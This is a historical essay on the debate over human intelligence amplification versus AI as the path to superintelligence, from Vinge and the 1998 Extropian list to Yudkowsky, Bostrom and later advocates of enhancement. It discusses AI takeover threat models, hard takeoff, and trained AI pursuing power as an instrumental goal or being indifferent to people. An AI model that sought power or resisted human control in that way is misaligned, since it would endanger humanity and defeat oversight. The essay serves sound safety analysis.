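Bostrom expected that once the hardware was good enough, researchers could build superintelligence from scratch within perhaps a few years. If the software proved very hard to write, he thought the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people, running faster than their originals. In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge said uploading had "a special virtue", because it avoided most people's reasons for thinking superhuman minds impossible. He added that the most conservative form of uploading would yield only weak superhumanity, and the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves".

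Vinge meant this as a limitation, but it has an advantage for safety. A person whose mind runs faster without becoming greater in kind has less reason to lose sympathy with ordinary people. That person would still have the rivalrous instincts humans evolved, however, and would think at a speed ordinary people could not match.

### Whether amplified people would notice

Unknowability matters to the safety argument because people can guide only what they at least partly understand. Sullivan thought the future would bewilder mainly those who stood still. He doubted that people at the front of progress, who were constantly revising their ideas, would be unable to follow it. Michael Lorrey took this further on the list and called the Singularity a horizon that would move away as people approached it, because their intelligence would rise and let them see further, so nobody would ever reach it.

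In a message of 19 September, Vinge accepted that someone who became greater than human would be right to see a horizon, and that "augmented participants might take it in stride". He still preferred the word "Singularity", because a horizon implies that the same person keeps walking towards it. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, yet few people would call the child an improved embryo.

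Lorrey's argument describes gradual amplification well, but it applies only to those who take part. He thought different levels of civilisation would coexist on one planet, some incomprehensible to others, with "niches and reservations" for those who were behind. People on a reservation depend on what their more powerful neighbours decide. An amplified person might therefore find the transition smooth and intelligible, while unaltered people could neither follow nor influence it.

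### Max More's Surge

Max More disputed two assumptions about speed. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves smarter. A machine of the same quality would face the same difficulty. Even if it ran faster, it would still have to do experiments and wait for the results, and its imagination would still be limited.

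The other assumption, which he found even more doubtful, was that everything would change within weeks once a superhuman mind existed. More argued that to alter the world, such a mind would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change much faster than in the 1990s but no sudden break. He allowed an exception if mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived first, since physical change would then be quicker.

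In the same comment he wrote that superintelligence was most likely to come from "a better integration of human and machine" and could then spread quickly. He thought that even a greatly advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference compared with billions of augmented humans working through networked corporations.

More was arguing about pace and did not present this as a reason to think amplification is safe, but it could be one. If billions of people are already amplified when a far more capable mind appears, they are better able to restrain it, whether it is a machine or one of them. Sandberg's case for rapid diffusion suggests the same conclusion.

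But the route to superintelligence that More thought most likely is also the one that would be slowed the least. He said that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and that a lone one would change little. Widespread amplification would produce many. Institutions would still slow them down, but billions of smarter people could also reform those institutions faster. Institutions can restrain a superhuman mind only while it needs other people, and Vinge had told Benford that he expected superhumans to build their own infrastructure before long.

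### Hanson's objection in numbers

In a message to the list, Hanson argued that the real dispute was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that, given a billion years, human descendants might produce superhuman minds and a world that is hard to imagine now. Vinge expected those minds within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson wanted an analysis to support this timeline.

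The only argument Vinge had offered was his evolutionary analogy about faster simulations. Hanson took it to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of economic growth.

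Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. If that power kept growing at its usual rate, machines would contribute most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards but much slower than a transition that takes days or weeks.

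In his comment Hanson also examined a common argument for an explosion, which involves an engineer that is working to make itself 1% smarter. If its intelligence multiplies its productivity, and the next 1% is always as hard as the last, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in a finite time. Hanson rejected the assumption that the task stays equally hard, since people usually make the easiest improvements first.

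The effect is easy to calculate, though Hanson gave no figures beyond the 1%. Let the first gain take a time T. The engineer is then 1.01 times as intelligent, so the second gain takes T/1.01, the third T/1.01², and so on. The total time for an unlimited number of gains is

T × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = T ÷ (1 − 1/1.01) = 101T.

If T is one month, the engineer would pass every finite level of intelligence within eight years and five months. The first doubling would take about half of that time, the second would take about half of the remaining time, and so on.

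Now suppose that each gain is also 1% harder than the one before. The extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra intelligence, and every gain takes the full time T. Intelligence still grows without limit, but so does the time required, and each doubling takes about as long as the last. These are the results for several assumptions:

| How each further 1% gain changes | Time for unlimited gains | First doubling | Second doubling |
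|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 101T | about 51T | about 25T |
| 0.5% harder each time | 202T | about 59T | about 42T |
| 1% harder each time | No limit | about 70T | about 70T |
| 2% harder each time | No limit | about 100T | about 200T |
| Equally hard, plus a fixed wait W | No limit | about 51T + 70W | about 25T + 70W |

An explosion therefore requires ability to grow faster than difficulty, and a fairly small change in the assumption decides whether it happens. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, had suggested modelling the growth of intelligence this way, by assuming some relation between the difficulty of each improvement and the resources available for it, but he warned that the results could be no better than the assumptions.

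Hanson's evidence about difficulty came mostly from people whose intelligence had already been amplified. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had made engineers much "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Hanson explained that "their design tasks got harder". By Vinge's broad definition, these engineers were using intelligence amplification to build hardware for further amplification, and growth was steady.

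On the list, Sullivan pointed out the other half of this loop. He thought engineers could not have designed the current chips without the previous ones, at least not in two years. So the tools may have kept progress going when it would otherwise have slowed. He saw no reason for the loop to be explosive rather than exponential, which corresponds to the table's third row.

Its last row matters most for comparing amplification with AI. Smarter researchers cannot shorten delays that depend on how fast a body heals or how long a side effect takes to appear. Suppose, in an example that neither Vinge nor Hanson used, that each new brain implant makes its users 10% more intelligent, and that surgeons must follow patients for five years before the researchers can safely receive the implant themselves. Doubling the researchers' intelligence would take eight rounds, or at least forty years, however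 quickly they designed each implant. AI developers who needed one day to test each 1% gain would wait only seventy days to double their AI's intelligence.

Researchers could shorten the human process by testing several implants at once or by accepting more risk, and competition would encourage them to do both. But they still could not use the next generation's intelligence before that generation existed. Amplification may therefore be slower than AI even if the human brain is the easier starting point. A slower pace would help other people keep up, but it would also make AI more likely to arrive first. A fixed wait between generations also rules out infinite growth in a finite time for machines, but a wait of an hour or a day would still allow a takeoff far too fast for people to manage.

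### Vinge on takeoff speed and the arms race

In his reply to More, Vinge still expected a very fast transition but wrote that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". He told Hanson that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like. That fits Bostrom's point, because a soft takeoff would give people time to act on what they worked out.

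In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge described an arms race between two states. Each is convinced that the first to succeed will win for good, and both take very big chances in the final hours. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. He thought even nuclear war, which he considered more likely than most people did in the 1990s, would probably have little effect on technical progress. Five years after this reply, he added a later version of the arms race to the 1993 essay.

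The superhuman intellect in this scenario need not be a machine, and a state could also try to amplify its officers and analysts. But a government that believes the first success is final will choose the fastest method it has. If medical delays slow amplification, such a race favours AI, or amplification without medical trials, because neither side could accept the slow pace that would make amplification safer.

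In the message that Hanson forwarded, Vinge wrote that AI had a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". Amplification "might be slow in developing", but once it happened it might be explosive, and it might surprise the public by growing out of research that seemed irrelevant. A long development period therefore does not guarantee a soft takeoff. It gives people time to prepare only if they recognise what is developing, and Vinge had complained in 1993 that most of the researchers involved did not.

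He then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called betting on them really foolish. He put first a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, made of many small cooperating processors, and second no Singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third with Metaman, the biophysicist Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as a single global organism, which Vinge thought would probably have a very gentle takeoff.

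The ranking is hard to reconcile with the 1993 talk, where Vinge called amplification very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Five years later he ranked one of the most dangerous outcomes first and put amplification behind the possibility that nothing would happen. He did not say that he had changed his mind about how easy amplification was. But if the ranking was right, people who wanted amplification to bring about the Singularity could not simply wait for it to arrive first.

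### The end of the debate and a minority for amplification

On the day he forwarded Vinge's message, Hanson gave up his attempt at a focused discussion with the words "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis behind it. Now he concluded that Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed, which were not part of the concept. Max More later made a similar but milder remark in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, telling the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Vinge's usage seemed to leave the exact definition open.

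Hanson was right that Vinge never supplied a model of growth, but he was a little hard on Vinge, who had named signs by which readers could check his expectations. Vinge said he would bet against a Singularity if programmers went on designing large systems step by step. He thought one was likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods and the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later were best described in animal terms. Modern AI developers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour, which is close to the second sign, though this approach became dominant somewhat later than Vinge suggested. That sign concerned progress towards superhuman machines, and Vinge offered no comparable one for amplified people.

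The Extropians were still interested in Vinge's other routes to the Singularity. In a message that month, Yudkowsky told Hanson that if the Singularity came through neurological enhancement, his own description of a self-improving AI and all his conclusions from it would be "totally irrelevant". But much of the list was arguing about that description.

The safety question came up openly the following summer. A subscriber called den Otter wrote that creating a superintelligent machine and hoping for its benevolence was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, agreed. He wrote that he had been promoting amplification over AI all along, and that no other issue had alienated him so much from the official Extropian and transhumanist movements. He thought he and den Otter were in the minority.

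Den Otter's alternative was to develop uploading and then upload everyone involved in the project at the same moment, so nobody would have a head start. This would settle the rivalry within the project but do nothing for people outside it. Yudkowsky replied that if the first uploads turned out to be charitable, it would be much safer to belong to the second wave, because the first would be more like suicide volunteers. Den Otter expected to test the procedure on animals and then on humans, preferably people who did not grasp "the full potential of being uploaded". Yudkowsky answered, "You have to be kidding." The plan would put less informed people at the mercy of the future superhumans, although den Otter wanted to avoid being in that position himself with a machine.

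## Why early AI safety writers put AI first

Yudkowsky dismissed den Otter's uploading plan in 1999, but he had a strategy of his own to defend. He was a self-taught writer who had turned nineteen during the 1998 debate. Over the next decade he made the fullest case against waiting for amplified people. He recommended AI throughout, but his explanation of why a superhuman AI would be safe changed completely.

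### A short transition

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky divided the Singularity into two stages. The first, slower stage begins when a mind that surpasses humans, perhaps in only one field, starts to affect history. Progress accelerates, societies break apart, and people face the threat of war fought with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He thought this stage could last a generation. The second begins when the new minds write a "seed AI", his term for an AI designed to improve itself up to and past the human level. The Singularity might then be over in a fraction of a second. He added in brackets that a "quick-kill Singularity via AI" avoids the dangers of the slower stage.

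In the same debate, Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would give people time to think. Yudkowsky wanted a fast one because people would be in danger for as long as it lasted. A fast transition gives enemies less time to use new weapons on each other, but it also gives people less time to notice that a new mind has bad goals, so it is the better choice only if bad goals are unlikely.

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected superintelligent beings to be better than humans at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He wrote that if they exterminated humanity, their reasons would convince any victim intelligent enough to understand them. He thought it dangerous to give an AI arbitrary goals, and preferred provisional ones that would collapse and leave it inert if its reasoning went wrong. He admitted that all this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that he could be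 "suicidally wrong" if they do not.

On this view, human ancestry is no advantage, because all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same morality. An amplified person and a machine would end up wanting the same things, and only the dangers along the way would matter. Vinge's safety argument depends on human motives surviving amplification, so amplification would then offer nothing but delay. Yudkowsky also saw amplification as a stage on the way to AI. He thought the first transhumans would usually need less than a year to write a seed AI, and he was willing to let neurosurgically altered specialists try if ordinary programmers failed.

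### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this preference into a strategy, which he went on revising over the next year. He wanted at least one transhuman mind to exist with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity first. To compare the possible routes, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came earlier:

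| Technology | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults altered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking mind and computer, as in Vinge's fiction | 2020 |
| People altered as children and old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

These dates favour AI less than his conclusion suggests. He expected AI no sooner than the headbands, and five years later than the altered adults. AI's advantage was that money and effort could speed it up more easily, so he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. Volunteers would develop the core software openly. Companies would use it to find errors in their programs, and would improve it for their own profit. Uploading was too far off for any such effort to help. The headbands would also have been hard to speed up, because volunteers cannot download and test a brain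 interface as they can software.

Yudkowsky kept amplification as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology came first. Researchers would attach tiny devices to individual neurons, hoping to produce somebody who could write a seed AI or otherwise rescue humanity. But devices that work inside a living body are much harder to make than weapons, so he thought the weapons would probably exist already and the researchers might have to cut corners on safety. He also proposed a milder method, in which people would watch images of their own brain activity and learn to notice when they were rationalising. He hoped some of them would become reliably hard to corrupt. That comes closer than most amplification projects to the change Vinge thought people needed, but Yudkowsky doubted that any government would give such people ultimate power.

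He also considered the objection that superhuman minds of human origin might be nicer than those that began as AIs. He doubted that origin made any difference, but argued that even if it did, sabotaging AI to help uploading would be a mistake, because it would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

This argument depends on how good an AI Singularity would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that backing AI gives a 50% chance of reaching a Singularity before a war, and waiting for uploads gives a 30% chance. If a Singularity that starts with people is worth 100, backing AI is better as long as an AI Singularity is worth more than 60. Yudkowsky thought the two were worth about the same, which clearly favors backing AI. But if half of all AI Singularities killed everybody, an AI Singularity would be worth at most 50, and waiting would be better. The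 argument also depends on the war being imminent, and 2010 passed without any nanotechnological weapons.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They dropped the plan for an open-source AI industry and intended to have a private research team design the seed AI.

### Motives that somebody has to design

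A year later, Yudkowsky no longer expected an AI to find the right morality without help. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out how programmers might build a "Friendly" AI, one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He argued that complicated human traits do not appear in a machine by themselves, so a machine will neither resent its makers nor be kind to them unless something gives it those traits.

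Retaliation was his main example. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so a person in a fight has no time to work out whether hitting back will deter the attacker, and evolution supplied an instinct instead. An AI running at billions of steps a second could work it out every time, using very little of its computing time. If its goal was to reduce traffic accidents, it would retaliate only when doing so reduced them, and it would have no reason to develop a lasting desire for revenge.

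He explained selfishness similarly. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves. He insisted that evolution added selfishness and that a mind can do without it. A Friendly AI would never have had any selfishness to suppress, whereas suppressing it in an evolved mind would be "untenable", especially if that mind could modify itself.

Vinge had suggested only that a mind built from scratch might be more benign, and Yudkowsky now had an explanation of why. He applied it to power as well, arguing that people fear power because they live among humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that it is a mistake to extend this fear to minds in general. If power corrupts only humans, he reasoned, a Friendly AI could acquire superintelligence and material power as fast as possible. If he was right, amplification would give superhuman abilities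 to the only minds known to abuse power.

But a mind without selfishness is not necessarily kind, and Yudkowsky planned to base the AI's kindness on that of people. He wanted it to share the mental processes by which humans in general arrive at their moral views, rather than simply adopt its programmers' opinions, and to reason as an idealised altruist would. An amplified person already has those processes, but the designers of a Friendly AI have to identify them, reproduce them in a very different kind of mind, and leave out the rivalry that accompanies them in humans. If they succeed, the AI could well be better than an amplified human, but they have far more ways to fail.

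### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky (2008) made his most careful comparison of the two routes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press collection on global catastrophes. When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 work.

He thought people should ask whether an alternative to AI was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that they would not become attached to an option they did not have. As a deliberately extreme case, he imagined scanning people into computers neuron by neuron and gradually making them superintelligent before anybody built an AI. The computers would need far more computing power than a brain, because they would have to simulate all of its messy biology. Researchers able to scan a whole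 brain would already have spent years studying detailed pictures of its circuits, and to improve the scanned mind they would also have to understand how those circuits produce intelligence. By then, he argued, somebody would almost certainly have used the same computers and knowledge to build an AI.

Yudkowsky compared amplifying human intelligence to enlarging a living bird until it was the size and speed of a Boeing 747. The engineers would still have to learn aerodynamics, and they would also have to keep the bird alive. Vinge had argued that amplification is easier because the brain has already solved the hardest problems. Yudkowsky answered that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Its parts work within narrow limits, and even a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can cause serious mental illness.

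Modest enhancement avoids that danger but achieves less. Caffeine may make some people a little smarter, but it will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. Yudkowsky thought the effort might be better spent on finding an extremely intelligent living person to work on the same problem. Enhancing people enough to give them abilities nobody yet has would move the brain further from its natural design and increase the risk of insanity. He thought an insane or evil person with superhuman intelligence would also be a global catastrophic risk, since they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

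Yudkowsky considered both fields at the start of his career and said he chose AI mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. Regulators might not approve the experiments, and even a genius takes years to learn a subject. He did not oppose enhancement, but wrote that anyone who wanted enhanced people to arrive before AI would probably have to work hard to speed up enhancement, because he would be difficult to persuade to slow down his own work on AI. He objected to neglecting Friendly AI while waiting for enhanced people to solve the problem, because the wait could be fatal if AI came first, and earlier work on Friendly AI would do no harm if it didn't.

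Yudkowsky concluded that AI was "the road we will end up taking", but he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation. He said he might change jobs if somebody found a safe and powerful enough way to enhance people.

By then the case for putting AI first contained three claims: AI would come first whatever anybody preferred, designed motives could be better than inherited ones, and enhanced people would speed up AI anyway.

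### Whether AI would come first

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute explained in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) why machines have more room to improve than people. The skull limits the size of a brain, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Neurons are too slow for a brain to quickly carry out a computation with more than about a hundred sequential steps. Developers can copy a program as many times as their hardware allows and edit it directly.

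In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by selecting embryos. With full knowledge of the genes that affect intelligence, choosing the most promising of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, one of a hundred about 19, and one of a thousand about 24. The children would then need two decades or more to grow up and learn a profession. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could multiply the gain, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. Bostrom concluded that biological enhancement was feasible but would be slower than a breakthrough in AI and would lead at most to fairly weak forms of superintelligence.

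Small gains may matter more than Yudkowsky's remark about Einstein suggests. If everybody gained 11.5 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about nine times as many people would score above 145. Many more of them could then work on a hard problem, even if none were smarter than the smartest people alive today.

The forecast has held up well. AI systems now do much expert intellectual work, and nobody has yet enhanced a person beyond the normal human range. But developers got there by training large neural networks without first understanding intelligence, which Yudkowsky had not expected. Amplification therefore never had the head start that Vinge expected it to get from building on the human brain.

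The likelihood that AI will come first is a good reason to work on making it safe, but not to build it sooner. The Singularity Institute originally planned to do both. Because an AI's goals are hard to specify, safety work is more urgent and building AI is harder to justify.

People can also partly choose which comes first. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan relied on effort to speed up AI, so in principle people could also speed up enhancement or hold AI back. In 2008 he thought a few people could speed up a technology they liked, but that stopping one usually required everyone to agree. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he now recommends human enhancement as a way out, provided that people first manage to delay AI.

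### Whether designed motives would be better

Most of Yudkowsky's 2001 argument assumes that programmers can decide what an AI wants. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted this in 2012, warning that an AI modelled on the brain might have no clear "slot" for desirable goals, and that other opaque designs might have the same problem. They thought that specifying what humans value could be extraordinarily difficult even with a transparent design. Bostrom also became more doubtful. In 1998 he had found it hard to see why anybody would build a superintelligence that wanted only park benches. In his book he later described at length how builders could accidentally produce something just as absurd by giving a machine a goal that sounded harmless.

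The argument fits today's neural networks poorly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose programmers understood its goals and explained them to it, and which could inspect its own code for their mistakes. Modern developers shape a network's behaviour by training, then test it to see what they have produced. Such a network has no evolved selfishness, but its motives are not designed in Yudkowsky's sense either. If training gives it the wrong goal, it may seek power without having been corrupted, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom all made this point, which implies that minds that did not evolve may be dangerous too.

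Bostrom called the alternative augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and increasing its intelligence. He thought people would find it more attractive the more they despaired of other ways to control a superintelligence. It is available for uploads, enhanced people and organisations, but not for a newly built seed AI. But he cautioned that human motivation is complicated and poorly understood, and might not survive a huge increase in intelligence. Even biological enhancement might subtly alter what a person wants.

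So the claim that designed motives would be better holds only in principle. A designer who knew exactly how to specify and preserve good goals could probably improve on human nature, but nobody knows how to do that. The danger with augmentation is value drift, and its size depends on how much people increase intelligence. A child who gains twenty IQ points will still be within the range of people who have already lived, so there is plenty of evidence about how such people behave. There is no such evidence about minds far beyond that range, and Yudkowsky's warning about insanity applies fully to them.

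### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

In 1998, 1999 and 2008, Yudkowsky expected enhanced people to build AI, but his attitude to this changed. At first he saw it as a benefit, because he thought a seed AI would end the dangerous years. Once he thought that most ways of building a seed AI would be fatal, he saw it as a risk, because a single malicious or careless genius could build a fatal one.

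Enhanced people could also work on safety, so the outcome depends on whether they would speed up safety research more than AI development. Suppose that without them it would take thirty years to build a superhuman AI and forty years to learn how to make one safe. If enhanced researchers do both kinds of work twice as fast, the AI arrives after fifteen years, five years before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they double the speed of safety research but make AI development only 1.4 times as fast, safety research finishes after twenty years and the AI arrives after about twenty-one and a half. In this example, the speedup factor for safety research must be at least a third larger than the one for AI development for safety to be ready in time.

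Bostrom gave a reason to expect such a difference. People solve many problems by trial and error, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals may not allow a second attempt. Controlling one therefore depends unusually heavily on foresight and careful reasoning, which is the kind of work greater intelligence should help with most. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that more computing power lowers the level of genius needed to build an AI but does not make it any easier to ensure the AI is Friendly. Faster chips therefore help mostly with building AI, whereas cleverer researchers could help with both.

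That advantage is smaller now than it looked in 2001 or 2014. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on trained networks, and these experiments also take time and computing power. Enhanced researchers could also find better ways to train AI as well as to control it. Even so, the risk that enhanced people would speed up AI is a good objection to enhancing them only if they would speed up AI at least as much as safety research.

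The objection is strongest against uploading. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* warns that brain emulation, unlike most other ways of raising intelligence, could bring a major advance towards general AI even if it only partly succeeded. Researchers who failed to copy a particular person might still learn enough about brains to build a powerful machine. The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, point out that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. An attempt to upload people could therefore produce a machine without the human motives that made uploading seem safer.

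## Later readers who returned to amplification

While the early AI safety writers were arguing for AI first, other readers still hoped that people would become superhuman themselves, though most of them dropped Vinge's doubts about it. From about 2011, some safety writers returned to amplification for a narrower purpose. They wanted smarter researchers who could work out how to make a superhuman AI safe.

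### The merger without the doubts

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the amplification route famous. He described the Singularity as a merger of human biology with technology and dated it to 2045. He predicted that tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers, and that by the 2040s the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. Kurzweil still counted the result as human, because he defined the species by its habit of reaching beyond its limits.

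That definition settles by wording a question that Vinge left open. If whatever grows out of people counts as human, their successors remain human however they treat those who stay behind. The ratio also makes Moravec's problem worse, since a mind whose neurons do a billionth of the work has little practical reason to keep them. Kurzweil wrote at length about the dangers of new technology. For AI, his main remedy was to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in present society, so that later minds would reflect them. This works only if those values survive as minds grow, which Vinge doubted.

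A decade later, Eden (2016) drew a sharper contrast between the two routes. *The Singularity Controversy*, his report for policymakers from a London think tank called the Sapience Project, divides all accounts of the Singularity into two scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines arrive, which he calls one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger, which he calls "humanity's most magnificent transcendence". He thinks the two scenarios are in a race, and that its outcome may decide whether the Singularity is the best or the worst development in human history.

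Eden cites Vinge's 1993 talk for the intelligence explosion and the difficulty of confining a machine, but he cites Kurzweil for amplification. Two pages after the contrast, he contradicts it by warning that a superintelligence may be "lethally indifferent" to people, whether it is artificial, posthuman or alien. He points to pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, and to the sea mink, which hunters wiped out unintentionally. He thinks the indifference grows with the gap in intelligence. This is close to Vinge's fear about fellow-feeling, and if it is right, the second scenario can end as badly as the first for anyone who does not take part in it.

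### Wei Dai and the intelligence threshold

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who published one of the first designs for a digital currency, came to the subject through Vinge's fiction. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he recalls that *A Fire Upon the Deep* made him worry about an AI takeover when he was a first-year student. By 2004 he was arguing for a pause in AI development. His "plan A" was to stop AI and raise human intelligence, and he remembers being almost alone in this for many years.

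*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) argues for amplification on the grounds that humans seem just barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. A Friendly one is harder to build, so it would be surprising if both required the same minimum intelligence. It also assumes that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, presumably because less intelligent people cannot build one and highly intelligent people see the danger. If present researchers are near the intelligence level where this risk peaks, trying harder to build a Friendly AI makes things worse.

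Wei Dai proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of John von Neumann, which he put at an IQ of 180 or above, and delaying AI until they had grown up. He thought that even if the plan ended in disaster, human values would probably still have some influence on the future.

A commenter objected to the idea of a threshold. People build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and because knowledge accumulates, a species that could once build only windmills later built space shuttles. Given enough time, ordinary scientists might build a Friendly AI too. The argument therefore works only if time is limited. A reply in the same discussion put the limit at a hundred years at most, because uploads or enhanced people would probably arrive by then anyway.

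The discussion also took up Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that holding off on Friendly AI work would rarely help and might be fatal. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement, and Friendly AI much harder, then people trying to build Friendly AI take resources away from enhancement, may leak ideas to careless rivals, and can hardly campaign against AI while building one. Few people seem to have disagreed at the time. According to Wei Dai's post, Justin Shovelain had recently circulated a draft arguing for amplification first, and most of its roughly two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed.

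### Muehlhauser's hesitation

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by 2013, was less sure. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier, unfriendly kind. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140.

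He also considered keeping enhancement secret, so that only safety researchers would benefit. He thought this would be very hard unless the technique also carried something like a ten per cent chance of cancer, in which case perhaps only the most devoted would use it. If everyone could use it, enhancement would speed up the economy and science in general. This mattered most to him, because he leaned "sadly" towards the view that slower growth gives the world a better chance of getting AI right. He described reading some good economic news with glee and then remembering that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

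Muehlhauser worried that enhanced people might make AI arrive sooner even if they were well-meaning and competent. Vinge had not considered this, because he was not trying to delay AI. Muehlhauser did not discuss whether enhanced people would be cruel or indifferent.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that he might change jobs if somebody found a safe and powerful way to enhance people. Nobody did, but by the spring of 2023 he was recommending enhancement anyway, because he had lost hope that anyone would make AI safe in time. That spring he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In an interview that April he said that nobody would solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, within a few years, but that making people smarter at least had a chance of going right. He would have exempted AI systems from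 the halt if they worked only on biology and had not learned from text on the Internet.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give fuller reasons for making humans smarter in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares AI researchers with alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of having discovered how to make gold from actually knowing how. This kind of mistake usually doesn't kill everybody, but one about a superintelligence might. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would reach the point where whatever they expected to work did work.

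The historical evidence for that hope is mixed. Isaac Newton had one of the best minds on record and spent decades on alchemy. Someone cleverer might have seen through it, but Muehlhauser's doubt applies here, because the plan needs people whose confidence is accurate as well as people who can solve hard problems.

The supplement calls humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought it untenable to suppress selfishness in an evolved mind that could modify itself. He and Soares avoid that problem by asking for much less growth. Their researchers would only have to become clever enough to design a stable superintelligence with the right goals, not stay sane while their minds became millions of times larger.

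Vinge wished for people to become their own successors through amplification, whereas these researchers would use it to design a successor and could remain more or less human themselves. Their motives would have to survive only a modest change, which makes the plan easier to defend against Vinge's worry about growing away from one's former self. But the outcome would again depend on a machine. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a related criticism, that Yudkowsky and Soares object to building a superintelligence soon but not to building one eventually.

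Yudkowsky and Soares do answer Vinge's fear of an elite. They call worry about a power grab reasonable, and would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with good incentives. These precautions are also sensible against rivalry. They would work less well against someone who behaves altruistically only until enhancement makes that unnecessary, and an ambitious candidate has reason to appear altruistic during selection.

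### Benson-Tilsen's case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who gave up work on AI alignment to promote enhancement, has made the most detailed recent case for amplification. His 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably none of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived did. The overview opens with a table comparing the methods, and he warns repeatedly that he made up the numbers in it.

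Benson-Tilsen starts from an obstacle that he calls Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse that becomes brilliant and then declines. If evolution could have made a change to the brain but did not, the change probably had no effect on reproduction or harmed it. An easy improvement in intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback. He sees several ways round this. Engineers have metal, wires and plentiful electricity, which evolution lacked. A brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce, but is hardly one now. People may also accept having fewer descendants in return for being cleverer, a change that natural selection could not favour.

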